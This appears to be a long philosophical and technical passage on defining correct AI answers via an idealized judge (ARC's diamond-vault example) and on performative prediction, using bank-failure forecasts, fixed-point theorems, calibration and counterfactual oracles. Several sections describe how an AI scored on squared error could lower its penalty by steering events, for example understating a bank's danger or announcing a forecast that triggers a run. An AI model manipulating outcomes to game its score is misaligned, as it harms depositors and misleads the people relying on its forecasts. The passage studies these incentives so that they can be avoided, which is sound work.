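Philosophers who work on response-dependent definitions have tried to avoid the conditional fallacy in other ways. Their standard example is a chameleon that Mark Johnston described in 1993. It is green and sits in the dark, but it is shy and would instantly turn red if anyone turned on the light to look at it. If being green means that the animal would look green to normal viewers in good light, then it isn't green. The light changes the colour it was supposed to reveal, just as the judge's education changes the owner's belief.

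Johnston's solution was to define colours explicitly as dispositions. The chameleon in the dark has a disposition to look green, which it would lose if the light came on. Similarly, one could say that the facts in w are disposed to draw the answer "No human has learned the AI's ontology" from a suitable judge, although they would lose this disposition if such a judge appeared.

But this requires an account of what it is to have a disposition that disappears whenever anyone tests it. C. B. Martin called such dispositions finkish. His example was an electrical wire attached to a device he called an electro-fink. A live wire is normally one that would carry current if a conductor touched it. But the device detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire and cuts the power, so the wire is live now even though no current would flow if you touched it. Busck Gundersen's *Dispositions and response-dependence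 theories* treats the problems of defining dispositions alongside the conditional fallacy problems of response-dependent definitions.

David Lewis answered Martin in 1997 with his own case, in which a sorcerer is fond of a fragile glass. If anyone struck it, the sorcerer would instantly cast a spell to make it unbreakable. Lewis pointed out that the glass is fragile because of some property B that it has now, presumably the way its molecules fit together. Roughly, the glass is fragile if striking it would cause it to break, provided it kept B for long enough. The spell works by removing B, so the definition excludes its effect.

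Lewis's method gives the right result for the chameleon, which looks green if we keep its pigment as it is and turn on the light. The method doesn't help if the owner and the judge are the same person. To keep the owner's belief as it is while she learns about the camera, we would have to imagine someone who knows that the diamond has almost certainly gone and is still 95 per cent confident that it is safe. It is hard to say how such a person would answer any question. With the split standard, the owner's belief stays the same in w while the judge's changes in w*, so nobody has to hold both beliefs.

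Lewis's definition also faces counterexamples. *Lewis's revised conditional analysis revisited* (Busck Gundersen 2017) examines two kinds, due to Alexander Bird and Sungho Choi. In one kind, something masks the disposition without removing its basis, as when packing material stops a fragile glass from breaking. In the other, something mimics a disposition that the object lacks. Busck Gundersen concludes that no available strategy rescues the definition, since some fail and the rest threaten to make Lewis's changes unnecessary.

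Masking also affects the split standard. J* might know that the diamond is gone but have promised the guard not to tell anyone, so she would say nothing or lie. It is therefore safer to define the correct answer as what she would believe about w, and to treat what she says only as evidence of that belief.

### Keeping silent, and bending the conditions

Crispin Wright's provisional equations are the repair from the first section that puts the ideal conditions at the front. For the chameleon, the equation is that if the conditions were in place, the animal would be green if and only if a normal viewer judged it green. The equation holds because the chameleon is red and looks red under the light. But it does not cover the chameleon in the dark, or the owner in w.

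Wright's silence was meant to remove every case in which the ideal conditions change the facts. In 2011, Busck Gundersen argued that this still leaves cases in which the judge's response changes them. Suppose a second chameleon stays green in the light but turns red the moment anyone judges it to be green. Once a viewer does so, the judgement no longer matches the animal's colour, although the conditions that Wright asked for have been in place throughout. Busck Gundersen considered two ways to resist such counterexamples and found both insufficient.

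Questions about judges can also produce this effect. The statement "No fully informed judge has given a verdict today" may be true while a fully informed judge considers it, but her verdict that it is true makes it false. The split standard avoids this because she gives her verdict in w*, while the verdict is about w. If w contains no such judge, the statement is true in w whatever verdict she gives in w*.

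Simon Blackburn preferred to read the definitions flexibly, an approach philosophers call elasticity. A definition of colour then leaves us some freedom to choose which viewers and conditions count, so we can avoid ones that spoil the case. *Response-dependence and Conditional Fallacy Problems* (2013), also by Busck Gundersen, develops a related strategy, which lets the favourable conditions vary with the case. Daylight is usually good for judging colours, for instance, but it would be odd to count it as favourable for unexposed photographic paper, which it darkens. Busck Gundersen concluded that philosophers can defend response-dependent definitions against the conditional fallacy.

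A flexible reading may be enough to explain what we mean by "green", because we usually know when the light has affected a colour. But to decide which conditions spoil a question about the vault, someone grading an AI's answers would need to know what the true answer was before the judge learned anything, and that is what she wants to learn from the standard.

### Does the advice have to move anyone?

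Robert Johnson objected that Smith's advice model loses the connection Smith was defending, between your reasons for acting and what could motivate you. The example model makes the connection directly, because your ideal self would be motivated to act. On the advice model, your ideal self wants *you* to act, and it is unclear how her wanting this could motivate you. Johnson argued that if the advice model connects reasons with advice, it isn't about motivation at all, and if it connects them with motivation, it collapses into the example model and faces the same difficulties.

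In 1999 he extended the complaint to the existing attempts to avoid the conditional fallacy. He thought these attempts left people with reasons that could never properly explain why they acted.

Suppose a woman loves surprise parties and her friends are waiting next door to surprise her. A fully informed adviser would want her to go in, so on the advice model she has a reason to. But the reason is that there is a surprise for her, and she can't act on that reason without knowing about the surprise, which would spoil it.

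A fully rational person would not want to become more rational, so a simple theory implies that you have no reason to try. One reply is that you have a reason to do something if your ideal self would be motivated to do it under *some* description. Taking a logic class, for example, might also be a way to spend time with a friend, which a fully rational person could want. This gives you a reason to take the class, but it makes that reason depend on the friend. Someone with no friends in the class presumably has just as good a reason to learn logic.

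Johnson's objection is serious for a theory of reasons, but much less so for a standard for answers. "Yes, you are missing something" is correct if the owner is missing something, whether or not hearing it would move her to act. The correct answer may even be one she can't come to know, such as "The diamond is gone and you do not know it".

The objection matters more when the owner asks what she should do, because the AI then needs to give advice that someone with her knowledge and temper could follow. J* can take this into account, since the owner's temper and ignorance are facts about w. J* might recommend calling a locksmith instead of repairing the lock, just as the calm squash player tells the angry one to leave. But J* can't guarantee that the owner will understand why the advice is good.

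### Is the judge idle?

If J* makes no mistakes, the split standard always gives T(w), the true answer. We could then apparently leave J* out and say that the correct answer is the true one. The owner believed that the diamond was safe before anyone imagined J*, and J* answers correctly only because the owner did believe it.

Railton accepted a version of this about his own idealized adviser, Lonnie-Plus. He held that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie's body and tastes, the available drinks and so on. Lonnie-Plus would choose clear liquids because of those facts, but his choice isn't what makes the liquids good for Lonnie. Railton compared this to radioactive decay. If a sample of uranium has a one in five chance of decaying at a certain rate, an ideally informed physicist would give that event a probability of one fifth because that is its chance, and her estimate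 doesn't explain why the chance is what it is.

So in these cases J* does not *make* the answer true. She may still be useful, because a grader can't use the truth in w without knowing which part of the AI's picture the owner's question is about. The causal graphs in the first section had this problem, because they gave the right answers only after someone had matched each question to a variable. J* could do the matching because she understands both the owner's words and the AI's concepts.

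A recent debate about emotions suggests how to make this more precise. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson considered the view that something is worthy of pride if pride in it would be fitting. If pride involves the thought that a thing is splendid and yours, and pride is fitting when that thought is true, then being worthy of pride seems to amount to being splendid and yours. They concluded that pride "drops out of the explanation".

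Spencer Smith replied in the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy (2024) that this doesn't follow. On the view in question, to be worthy of pride is to have whatever property makes the thought involved in pride true. Your garden is therefore worthy of pride because it is splendid and yours, and because pride involves the thought that something is splendid and one's own. Smith called the second fact a "bridging" fact, and it concerns the response, pride, itself.

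Whether an answer is correct depends on both the facts and what the question means. "Yes" is the correct answer to "Do I believe the diamond is safe?" partly because the owner believes it is safe, and partly because those words ask about the owner's belief. When the AI represents the world in unfamiliar concepts, the idealized judge, J*, is there to determine what the question asks about, but she doesn't need to affect what the owner believes.

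For some questions, though, the judge might determine the answer rather than find it. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that builds a strawberry from scratch and puts it on a plate. They think it may be ambiguous which patterns of atoms count as a strawberry. If so, there is no true answer in w for J* to find. Her verdict settles the question if anything does, and two equally well-informed judges might disagree. ARC would rather ask where the object came from. "Did someone pick it from a strawberry plant?" has a clearer answer, and one can keep asking about that plant and the seed it grew from until one reaches a plant that existed before the AI did anything strange.

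### Finding the owner in the AI's picture

J* can judge what the owner believes only if she has a description of the owner, and that description may be in the AI's terms. She might find an enormous list of cells and voltages instead of "95 per cent confident". The split standard was supposed to define correct answers without anyone having to translate between ontologies in advance, but it seems to require translating a description of a person, who is much more complicated than a diamond.

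However, J* also has to translate to find the diamond, and by definition she has learned the AI's concepts. The new difficulty is that the target may be harder to recognize.

Another of ARC's examples suggests that the correct explanation could be recognizable. Alice asks Bob for the capital of France and he says "Paris". We explain this by supposing that he knows the answer and wants to be honest. According to Christiano and colleagues, this explanation corresponds to something happening in Bob's brain, even if nobody knows how it works. Suppose someone had replaced the relevant part of his brain with a tiny machine that works out the answer and makes him say it. Explaining his answer by saying that he learned it at school would then be plainly wrong. A judge who understood both the brain and the machine could tell these cases apart, although Alice couldn't.

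ARC's fuller treatment of miasma suggests how she might proceed when two sets of concepts fit together poorly. If guests at a party fell ill, Christiano and colleagues would intuitively want the AI to say that miasma was present as long as the illness had the usual cause of such outbreaks, even though the AI thinks of that cause as a virus. But if a terrorist got hold of the guest list and poisoned everyone on it, the AI should say that there was no miasma, because the illness had a different cause even though its pattern looks the same to the guests.

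J* could treat beliefs in the same way. When we say the owner believes the diamond is safe, we are explaining why she tells people so, sleeps soundly and hasn't called the police. J* would look for whatever normally produces this sort of behaviour and check whether it is producing the owner's. J* would find it harder to classify someone like Nick, who denies being superstitious about salt but still throws a few grains over his shoulder. People who know Nick well could disagree about him too, so this difficulty isn't a fault in the translation.

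J* used to be the owner, so she can remember what it was like to watch the video and be reassured, and can compare this memory with the AI's description. She doesn't have this advantage when the question is about the diamond or about somebody else, such as whether the guard believes that the diamond is safe.

J* is also limited by what the AI knows. Where the AI has no model of the owner's mind, she can rely only on her memory. If the owner asks about something J* doesn't remember and the AI never represented, her best verdict about w is "I don't know". An AI that followed the split standard would have to give the same answer.

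The split standard specifies that an AI should aim to give J*'s verdicts, but not how to train it to do so. No grader has learned a powerful AI's ontology, and an AI that has to predict what someone who had learned it would say about w could predict wrongly. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge remains.

### When there is more than one world to judge

The split standard also assumes there is a single world w for J* to describe. This holds for questions about what the owner believed or wanted when she asked, because the AI's answer comes too late to change what she believed or wanted then. But suppose she asks, "Will I inspect the vault tonight?" If the AI answers yes, this reminds her to go, and she does. If it answers no, she assumes there is no need and stays home.

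There are now two possible worlds to judge, one for each answer, and J* can describe both perfectly. She judges that the owner inspects the vault in the world where the AI answered yes, and doesn't in the world where it answered no. Each answer agrees with J*'s verdict about the world in which the AI gives it, so both pass. If the owner instead enjoys proving the AI wrong, and so stays at home after a yes and inspects the vault after a no, both answers fail.

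Giving J* more information doesn't help, because she already knows everything about both worlds. Moving her further away doesn't help either. With the second chameleon, the judge's verdict changed the animal's colour. The split standard dealt with this by keeping her verdict in w*, where it couldn't affect anything in w. But the AI has to give its answer in w, where the owner will read it and decide what to do.

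## Will the bank fail? A forecast that changes the event

So far, the vault's owner has been the only person reading the AI's answers. Now suppose an AI publishes the chance that a certain bank will fail next week, and that depositors and the government both read it. The forecast may worry depositors into withdrawing their money, which makes failure more likely, or worry the government into lending the bank money, which makes failure less likely. "Will the bank fail?" is therefore a performative question, which means that giving an answer affects which answer is correct.

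A reaction function, R, gives the probability R(p) that the bank will fail after the AI announces a probability p of failure. If an announcement of 20 per cent leads to a 30 per cent chance of failure, then R(0.2) = 0.3 and the announcement was wrong. An announcement is self-consistent if it is still correct after people have heard it, so that R(p) = p.

### Three banks

Consider three banks whose depositors and governments react differently. To keep things simple, suppose that saying nothing has the same effect as announcing zero.

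The *steady* bank has a few nervous depositors. Its chance of failing is 5 per cent if the AI says nothing, and each percentage point the AI announces adds half a point, so R(p) = 0.05 + 0.5p. If the AI announces 5 per cent, the chance rises to 7.5 per cent. An answer is self-consistent if it equals the chance of failure after the AI announces it, which means p = 0.05 + 0.5p. The only solution is p = 0.10, or 10 per cent.

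Depositors at the *fragile* bank ignore any forecast under 30 per cent, but at 30 per cent or more they all rush to withdraw their money. R(p) is therefore 0.05 when p is under 0.3, and 0.9 otherwise. Forecasts of 5 per cent and 90 per cent are both self-consistent, because nobody runs after the first and everybody runs after the second.

The *protected* bank is in serious trouble, but the government will rescue it if the forecast reaches 50 per cent. R(p) is 0.8 when p is under 0.5, and 0.1 otherwise. No announcement is self-consistent, because a forecast under 50 per cent is too low, and a forecast of 50 per cent or more triggers the rescue that makes it too high.

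| Bank | Chance of failure if the AI says nothing | Self-consistent announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 5% | 10% |
| Fragile | 5% | 5% and 90% |
| Protected | 80% | None |

Suppose the idealized judge, J*, knows the whole reaction function and answers about the world in which the AI gives its forecast. For the steady bank, she can tell the AI to announce 10 per cent. For the fragile bank, she knows what would follow from every possible announcement, but she has no single probability to report until the AI has chosen which announcement to make. For the protected bank, she knows that any number the AI announces will be wrong.

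The bank will either fail or survive, so there will be a fact for J* to report. But that fact depends partly on what the AI says, and the AI was consulting J*'s verdict to decide what to say.

### Can a public forecast come true?

Economists argued about this long before anyone asked an AI. In 1928, the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern published a book on economic forecasting that he had written while visiting Harvard, which then had a well-known forecasting service. Morgenstern thought the economy was too complex for the regular patterns the service relied on. His more basic objection, according to Walter Friedman's *Fortune Tellers* (2014), was that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure".

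Morgenstern compared forecasting to the contest between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty. Each tries to guess what the other will do, knowing that the other is guessing too, so neither can settle on an answer. Morgenstern thought this paradox was insoluble and got worse with more than two people, as in any real economy.

He was right about the protected bank. But his claim was about any widely accepted forecast, and the steady bank is a counterexample. Two papers published in 1954 showed that such counterexamples are common. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* dealt with prices, and a paper by Herbert Simon dealt with elections. Voters might move toward the candidate who is ahead in the polls (a bandwagon effect) or toward the one who is behind (an underdog effect). Simon asked whether a pollster could allow for these effects and publish a forecast that came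 true.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call the shared result the GMS theorem, after the three economists. It holds that if R is continuous, at least one self-consistent forecast exists. Simon's proof needs only a pencil:

1. Draw a square. The horizontal axis is the announced probability, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis is the probability that results.
2. Draw the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Points on it are those where the result equals the announcement.
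3. Mark R(0) somewhere on the left-hand side of the square. It can't be below the diagonal, which starts at the bottom there.
4. Mark R(1) somewhere on the right-hand side. It can't be above the diagonal, which ends at the top.
5. Join the two marks without lifting the pencil or leaving the square. The line has to touch the diagonal somewhere, and that point is a self-consistent forecast.

R(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1, so if it is continuous, it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1. For forecasts made up of several numbers, such as the prices of many goods, the proof needs Brouwer's fixed point theorem, from topology. The theorem doesn't apply to the protected bank because its R jumps from 0.8 to 0.1 at the point where the government steps in, so the graph goes from above the diagonal to below it without touching it.

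The dispute is then about whether real reactions are continuous. In a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education*, the cosmologist John Barrow called Simon's argument invalid because Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". For example, a depositor either withdraws her money or doesn't. Barrow was answering a reviewer of his book *Impossibility*, who had said this objection missed the point about self-consistent prediction.

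Barrow's objection is strong if the forecast has to be a plain yes or no, but weaker if it is a probability. The blog post *Fixed points and free will* considers someone who reads the probabilities of her own possible actions and then chooses partly at random. If her chance of doing each thing changes continuously with what she reads, there is always some set of probabilities that would be correct after we told her. A crowd can have a similar effect even if nobody acts at random. If 10,000 depositors would each withdraw their money at a slightly different forecast probability, the total withdrawn rises in tiny steps, and R may be nearly continuous. A single official with a fixed threshold is much more likely to make R jump.

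Even where the theorem guarantees a self-consistent forecast, the AI may be unable to use it. Suppose the government is slightly unpredictable, so that the protected bank's chance of failing falls steadily from 80 per cent to 10 per cent as the forecast rises from 49 to 51 per cent. R is now continuous, and there is a self-consistent forecast of about 49.9 per cent. But in this range, each extra point in the forecast lowers the chance of failure by 35 points, so a forecast of 49 per cent would be wrong by 31 points. To use the self-consistent forecast, the AI would have to know the government's reactions more precisely than anyone is likely to.

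If the fragile bank's chance of failure instead climbs steadily from 5 to 90 per cent as the forecast rises from 29 to 31 per cent, a forecast of about 29.6 per cent becomes self-consistent, in addition to 5 and 90 per cent. Continuity therefore guarantees at least one self-consistent answer, but may give J* more to choose from.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's work to a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. He asked when a public prediction would be statistically correct if people believed it. He found that, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a correct prediction might not exist unless it used only a very narrow class of data.

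### A box that does the opposite

Every forecast about the protected bank turns out wrong, but only as a side effect of the government's effort to save it. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box built to make predictions fail. It has a red light and a green light, and when you feed it a prediction of which one it will flash, it flashes the other. A beginner could write a program that does the same.

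Ismael pairs this box with the intelligence that Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814, which knows the laws of nature and the position and momentum of every particle. If this intelligence has to reveal its prediction to the box, the prediction will be false, even though it seems able to predict everything in a deterministic universe.

If you try to predict your own version of the program, you can work out exactly what it will do for each input. But the input is your prediction, so you first have to predict what you will predict. If you conclude that you will say "green", the program will flash red, so you should say "red". But then it will flash green. Extra computing power doesn't help, because however quickly you reach a prediction, the box acts after receiving it.

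Somebody else can predict the box easily. If your friend hears you say "green" and secretly writes down "red", she will be right. J* is in your friend's position if the AI has already answered, but in yours if the AI is going to announce whatever J* decides.

Ismael also explains why none of this contradicts determinism. Knowing many facts about the past isn't enough to predict the future, since something else might interfere. You would also need to know that no facts are missing, and nobody inside the universe can learn that by collecting facts. In relativity, nothing can travel faster than light, so some of the influences on any future event have not yet had time to reach you. The laws can therefore fix the whole history of the universe without anyone inside it being able to forecast it completely.

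The box has no correct forecast because its response jumps at a threshold, as the protected bank's does. Suppose the box is given a probability p that it will flash green, and it flashes red if p is at least 0.5 and green otherwise. Then no value of p is correct. But if the box instead flashes green with probability 1 − p, a forecast of 50 per cent is self-consistent. People who like to prove forecasters wrong may be more like this second box, since they don't all notice the forecast or care about it equally.

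Some questions have the opposite problem. Ismael imagines asking a machine, "Is the answer you are about to display 'yes'?" Either "yes" or "no" would be true, so the machine's knowledge doesn't constrain its answer. The AI has a limited form of this freedom when it forecasts whether the fragile bank will fail. Announcing 40 per cent would be wrong, but the AI can choose either 5 or 90 per cent, and the evidence about the bank will support whichever it picks.

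### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

Machine learning mostly ignored these problems until 2020, when Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt introduced a theory of performative prediction. Their theory lets the source of the data depend on the model's predictions, whereas the usual theory assumes the source is fixed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a video site that predicts you will like a video, shows it prominently, and so makes you more likely to watch it. A traffic service makes its own forecast wrong when it reports that a road is clear and drivers fill it.

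The theory distinguishes two things that a good predictive model might be:

- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that appear after people start using it.
- A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the smallest possible error once we count the effect that each model would have on the data.

In ordinary prediction, the same model satisfies both definitions. To see how they separate, give the AI a penalty equal to its squared error. If it announces p, the penalty is (1 − p)² when the bank fails and p² when it survives. The expected penalty is then

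*R(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − R(p))p².*

For the steady bank, the expected penalty simplifies to 0.05 + 0.4p. The stable, self-consistent forecast of 10 per cent has an expected penalty of 0.09. But the optimal forecast is "no chance of failure" (p = 0), which has the smallest penalty, 0.05, although the bank would then have a 5 per cent chance of failing. The AI lowers its penalty by understating the danger because this calms depositors, and a bank that almost never fails is easier to predict.

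This gap couldn't arise in the simplest version of the 1950s problem, where a self-consistent forecast of a price matched the price exactly and so had no error. A correct probability still leaves some error, because the event either happens or doesn't, and the AI may be able to reduce that error by making the event more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning, which means fitting the world as it currently is.

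Steering happens to help the fragile bank. Of the two self-consistent forecasts, 5 per cent has an expected penalty of 0.0475 and 90 per cent has one of 0.09, so the more accurate forecast is also the one that avoids a run. But if a run made failure 99 per cent likely, announcing 99 per cent would have an expected penalty of about 0.01, and the most accurate forecast would be the one that caused the run. An AI trained on that penalty would have a reason to announce that forecast.

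Developers can check whether a model is stable by releasing it, collecting new data, and seeing whether another model would fit the data better. They can't check optimality this way, since they don't see what would have happened under a different forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, where nothing you hear challenges what you already believe. A forecaster who announced 90 per cent for many fragile banks would see about nine in ten of them fail, and might never suspect that most would have survived under a different forecast.

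A common way of dealing with changing data is to retrain the model whenever they change. This works for the steady bank. If an AI publishes the 5 per cent chance it observed before making any forecast, the chance rises to 7.5 per cent. If it then publishes 7.5 per cent, the chance rises to 8.75 per cent, and the distance from 10 per cent halves every time. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that retraining converges on a single stable model if small changes in the model cause small enough changes in the data, given certain conditions on how the error is measured. Without those conditions, it may never settle. At the protected bank, retraining would take the forecast from 80 per cent to 10 per cent, back to 80 per cent, and so on.

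### Being right on average

If no single number is right for the protected bank, the AI could choose between two numbers at random. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed that a similar method can always make forecasts match outcomes on average, however people react to them, even if a small change in the forecast abruptly changes their reaction.

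The relevant standard is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives a 30 per cent chance happen 30 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Perdomo used a stronger version, multicalibration, which requires forecasts to also match outcomes within many groups, such as large banks or banks in one region. Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani had shown that forecasts could match outcomes under some conditions, but hadn't given an efficient way to find such forecasts.

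Perdomo's method turns the problem into a game against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. Statisticians already knew how to stay calibrated in such a game. One algorithm works as follows:

1. Keep a record of past forecasts and of how far each one was too high or too low.
2. If past forecasts near 1 were too low on balance, announce 1. If past forecasts near 0 were too high on balance, announce 0.
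3. Otherwise, announce a number at which the nearby errors, weighted by how close they are, cancel out.
4. After n rounds, stop learning. For each new case, pick one of the n forecasting rules from the earlier rounds at random, and use it.

Depositors or governments who react to a forecast are no worse than an opponent trying to defeat it, so the guarantee still holds. The remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves it. The error shrinks about as fast in ordinary prediction, where forecasts don't affect the outcome. Earlier methods for finding stable models required reactions to vary smoothly with the forecast, which excluded common cases such as schools that give extra help to any student whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off.

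We can work out such a forecast for the protected bank by hand. Suppose there are many banks like it. The AI announces a number just under 50 per cent for four banks in every seven, and exactly 50 per cent for the other three, choosing at random. The government ignores the four, which each have an 80 per cent chance of failing, and rescues the three, which leaves each with a 10 per cent chance. On average, half the banks fail, since (4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.1) ÷ 7 = 0.5. The AI announced about 50 per cent every time, so its record looks perfect.

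But none of these forecasts was right about the bank it described. Separating the banks with forecasts of exactly 50 per cent from those with forecasts just under 50 per cent would make this obvious. Perdomo's guarantee permits this because the tests the forecasts must pass treat nearly equal numbers nearly alike.

The forecasts can also be bad by other standards. In Perdomo's example, announcing p makes the chance of the event p + 0.01 if p is at most one half, and p − 0.01 if p is greater. Again, no single forecast is self-consistent. Mixing one half with a number just above it gives calibrated forecasts, but their expected squared error is about 0.25, close to the worst any forecast could do here. Always announcing 0, or always announcing 1, would reduce the error to 0.01, because the event would then have a 1% or 99% chance of happening.

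For the protected bank, accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. The calibrated mixture achieves an expected squared error of 0.25, the best that any forecast can achieve, but half the banks fail under it. If the AI announced 50 per cent for all of them, the government would rescue them all and only a tenth would fail. The depositors would be much better off, although the AI would look badly calibrated.

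The method also needs many rounds in which people react the same way. That may be realistic for a school making predictions about thousands of students, but a large bank fails once, and its failure may well change how people respond to the next forecast.

### Warnings that ought to fail

If a warning prompts the government to rescue a bank, we normally want the warning to turn out false. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) therefore objects to the goal of finding forecasts that come true after publication, at least where officials use forecasts to decide whom to help. Such forecasts are meant to support decisions, and making them self-consistent can defeat that purpose.

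Medicine has examples of both effects. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two kinds of hospital model. One predicts which discharged patients will soon be readmitted, so that staff can follow them up. If the follow-up works, the patient isn't readmitted and the prediction was wrong. The other predicts which patients are likely to die. If doctors respond to a high predicted risk by withdrawing life-saving treatment, the patient may die because of the prediction, which then counts as correct.

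Zezulka and Genin point out that the second kind of error, in which a forecast harms people and so comes true, is harder to notice because the outcome matches the forecast. They also describe a model, based on a real study from Pittsburgh, that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they had asthma. Asthma doesn't protect against pneumonia. Doctors had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, so fewer of them died. If a hospital had used the model to send low-risk patients home, more patients with asthma would have died, and the staff would have seen that something was wrong.

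They recommend predicting what would happen under each possible decision. For the protected bank, the AI could say that the chance of failure is 80 per cent without a rescue and 10 per cent with one. Both numbers stay correct whatever the government does, provided the forecast affects the bank only through the government's decision. These forecasts answer a different question from "Will the bank fail?", but probably the one the government needed to ask. They are less useful to a depositor, who has no control over whether there is a rescue and still wants to know whether to move her savings.

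### What would an honest forecast be?

Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty is circular when the answer affects the variable asked about. Under this definition, an honest answer is the most probable value given what the AI observes, but if the bank reacts to the forecast, that probability depends on the AI's policy (its rule for choosing answers).

Their definition covers answers that name a value, such as "yes" or "no", so suppose people treat "yes, it will fail" as announcing a 100 per cent chance of failure and "no" as announcing a zero chance.

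| Bank | Chance of failure after "yes" | Chance of failure after "no" | Answers that are probably true once given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 55% | 5% | Both |
| Fragile | 90% | 5% | Both |
| Protected | 10% | 80% | Neither |

Even for the steady bank, the question now has two acceptable answers, because a flat "yes" alarms enough depositors to make failure more likely than not. Only one probability was self-consistent for that bank.

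We could repair the definition by asking which outcome is more probable given what the AI observes and its policy for choosing answers. If the AI always says "yes" about the protected bank, survival is more probable, so "yes" is dishonest. If it always says "no", failure is more probable, so "no" is dishonest too. But suppose it says "yes" with probability 3/7 and "no" with probability 4/7. The bank's overall chance of failing is then exactly one half. The definition accepts any outcome that is at least as probable as the alternative, so both answers count as honest. Yet whichever answer the AI gives is probably false, and the AI knows this.

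That result seems unacceptable, and we can avoid it by having the AI also take its own answer into account. An answer would then be honest only if it is the most probable one given both what the AI observes and the fact that the AI gives that answer. This is self-consistency again, applied to yes-or-no answers. It allows neither answer for the protected bank but both for the fragile bank, so an AI could honestly give the answer that starts a run on the fragile bank.

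An honest person in the AI's position would presumably refuse to give a bare yes or no and explain that the government's reaction will decide the outcome. The AI can't say this in Friedl and colleagues' model, because an answer has to name a value of the variable. They mention that a question might ask for the AI's probability instead of its best guess, and that the definition would then need changing. But asking for a probability doesn't solve the problem for the protected bank, because no announced probability is correct in that case either.

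### Election forecasts and turnout

All three reaction functions above are invented. Measuring a real one is difficult because each election or bank crisis happens once, with one set of published forecasts, and nobody sees what would have happened with different forecasts.

Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes tried to get around this with experiments, published in 2020 as *Projecting Confidence*. They studied a change in American election coverage, which used to report mainly each candidate's share of the vote in the polls and now often reports each candidate's chance of winning. The two numbers can be very different. If a forecaster expects a candidate to get 52 per cent of a two-candidate vote, with a standard error of 2 points, the candidate's chance of winning is about 84 per cent. A reader who mistakes that chance for a share of the vote will think a close race is a landslide.

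In one experiment, Westwood and colleagues showed people forecasts of an imaginary race in different formats. Those shown a candidate's chance of winning were more certain about who would win, and many were confused about what the number meant. In another experiment, participants could pay to vote in a mock election and earned money if their side won. Lopsided forecasts made them less willing to pay. The researchers also looked at survey data from 2016, when many forecasts strongly favoured Hillary Clinton over Donald Trump. People who expected a decisive result were less likely to report having voted.

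The game shows that a forecast can change behaviour, but it is a poor guide to the size of the effect in real elections, where people vote partly from habit or a sense of duty and the ballot usually has several contests. The survey evidence is also limited, because confident people may differ from others in ways that also affect whether they vote, and some people who say they voted did not. Neither the game nor the surveys establish that forecasts made Clinton lose the election.

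Lower turnout also doesn't make a forecast wrong unless it affects one side more. If 52 of every 100 voters support the leader and 48 her opponent, and 5% of each group stays home, she still wins with 52% of the vote. But if more than 4 of her 52 supporters stay home and all of her opponent's supporters vote, she loses. Westwood and colleagues suspected that forecasts lower turnout more among the leader's supporters, which would make the forecasts partly self-defeating.

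But *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* reports a survey experiment in which people became more likely to vote for a party when they learned it was gaining in the polls. The experiment found no sign that voters rally to a losing party. A forecast could therefore persuade some people to support the leader and others not to bother voting for her. Overall, it may help her in some elections and hurt her in others.

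Either effect could matter in a close race even if it moved very few votes. Suppose that publishing the 84 per cent forecast lowers the leader's expected vote share by half a point, to 51.5 per cent. Her chance of winning falls to about 77 per cent. If the loss is proportional to how far the forecast is above 50 per cent, the self-consistent forecast is about 78.5 per cent. A forecaster who knew all this could publish that number and be right. In practice, forecasters don't know whether to correct the forecast upwards or downwards.

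## The counterfactual oracle: answering as if nobody will read the answer

Even an AI that has found the self-consistent forecast might give a different one, because a forecast that influences events can score well by making them easier to predict. Developers could remove this incentive by scoring the AI only when nobody reads its answer. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions, and safety researchers call one scored this way a counterfactual oracle.

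### Where the temptation comes from

At the steady bank, the announcement with the smallest expected squared error was "no chance of failure", although the self-consistent forecast was 10 per cent. This result comes from minimizing the expected penalty, R(1 − p)² + (1 − R)p², where R is short for R(p), the chance of failure after the AI announces p.

1. Multiply out the squares. The two terms in Rp² cancel, which leaves R(1 − 2p) + p².
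2. Put in the steady bank's reaction function, R = 0.05 + 0.5p. The first part becomes 0.05 + 0.4p − p².
3. Add the remaining p². The penalty is 0.05 + 0.4p, which rises with p, so the best announcement is p = 0.

The same penalty also equals (p − R)² + R(1 − R). The first term measures the forecast's error. The second measures how unpredictable the bank is, and is largest when failure is as likely as not. Announcing 10 per cent makes the first term zero and the second 0.09. Announcing zero makes them 0.0025 and 0.0475, for a lower total of 0.05.

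A forecaster with no influence over the bank can change only the first term, so she does best by reporting what she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if only honest reporting ever gets the best expected score. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved that every such rule can fail when forecasts influence events. For each rule, there are reaction functions under which exactly one forecast is self-consistent but some other forecast scores better. This happens even when the world dampens the forecast's influence, as the steady bank does.

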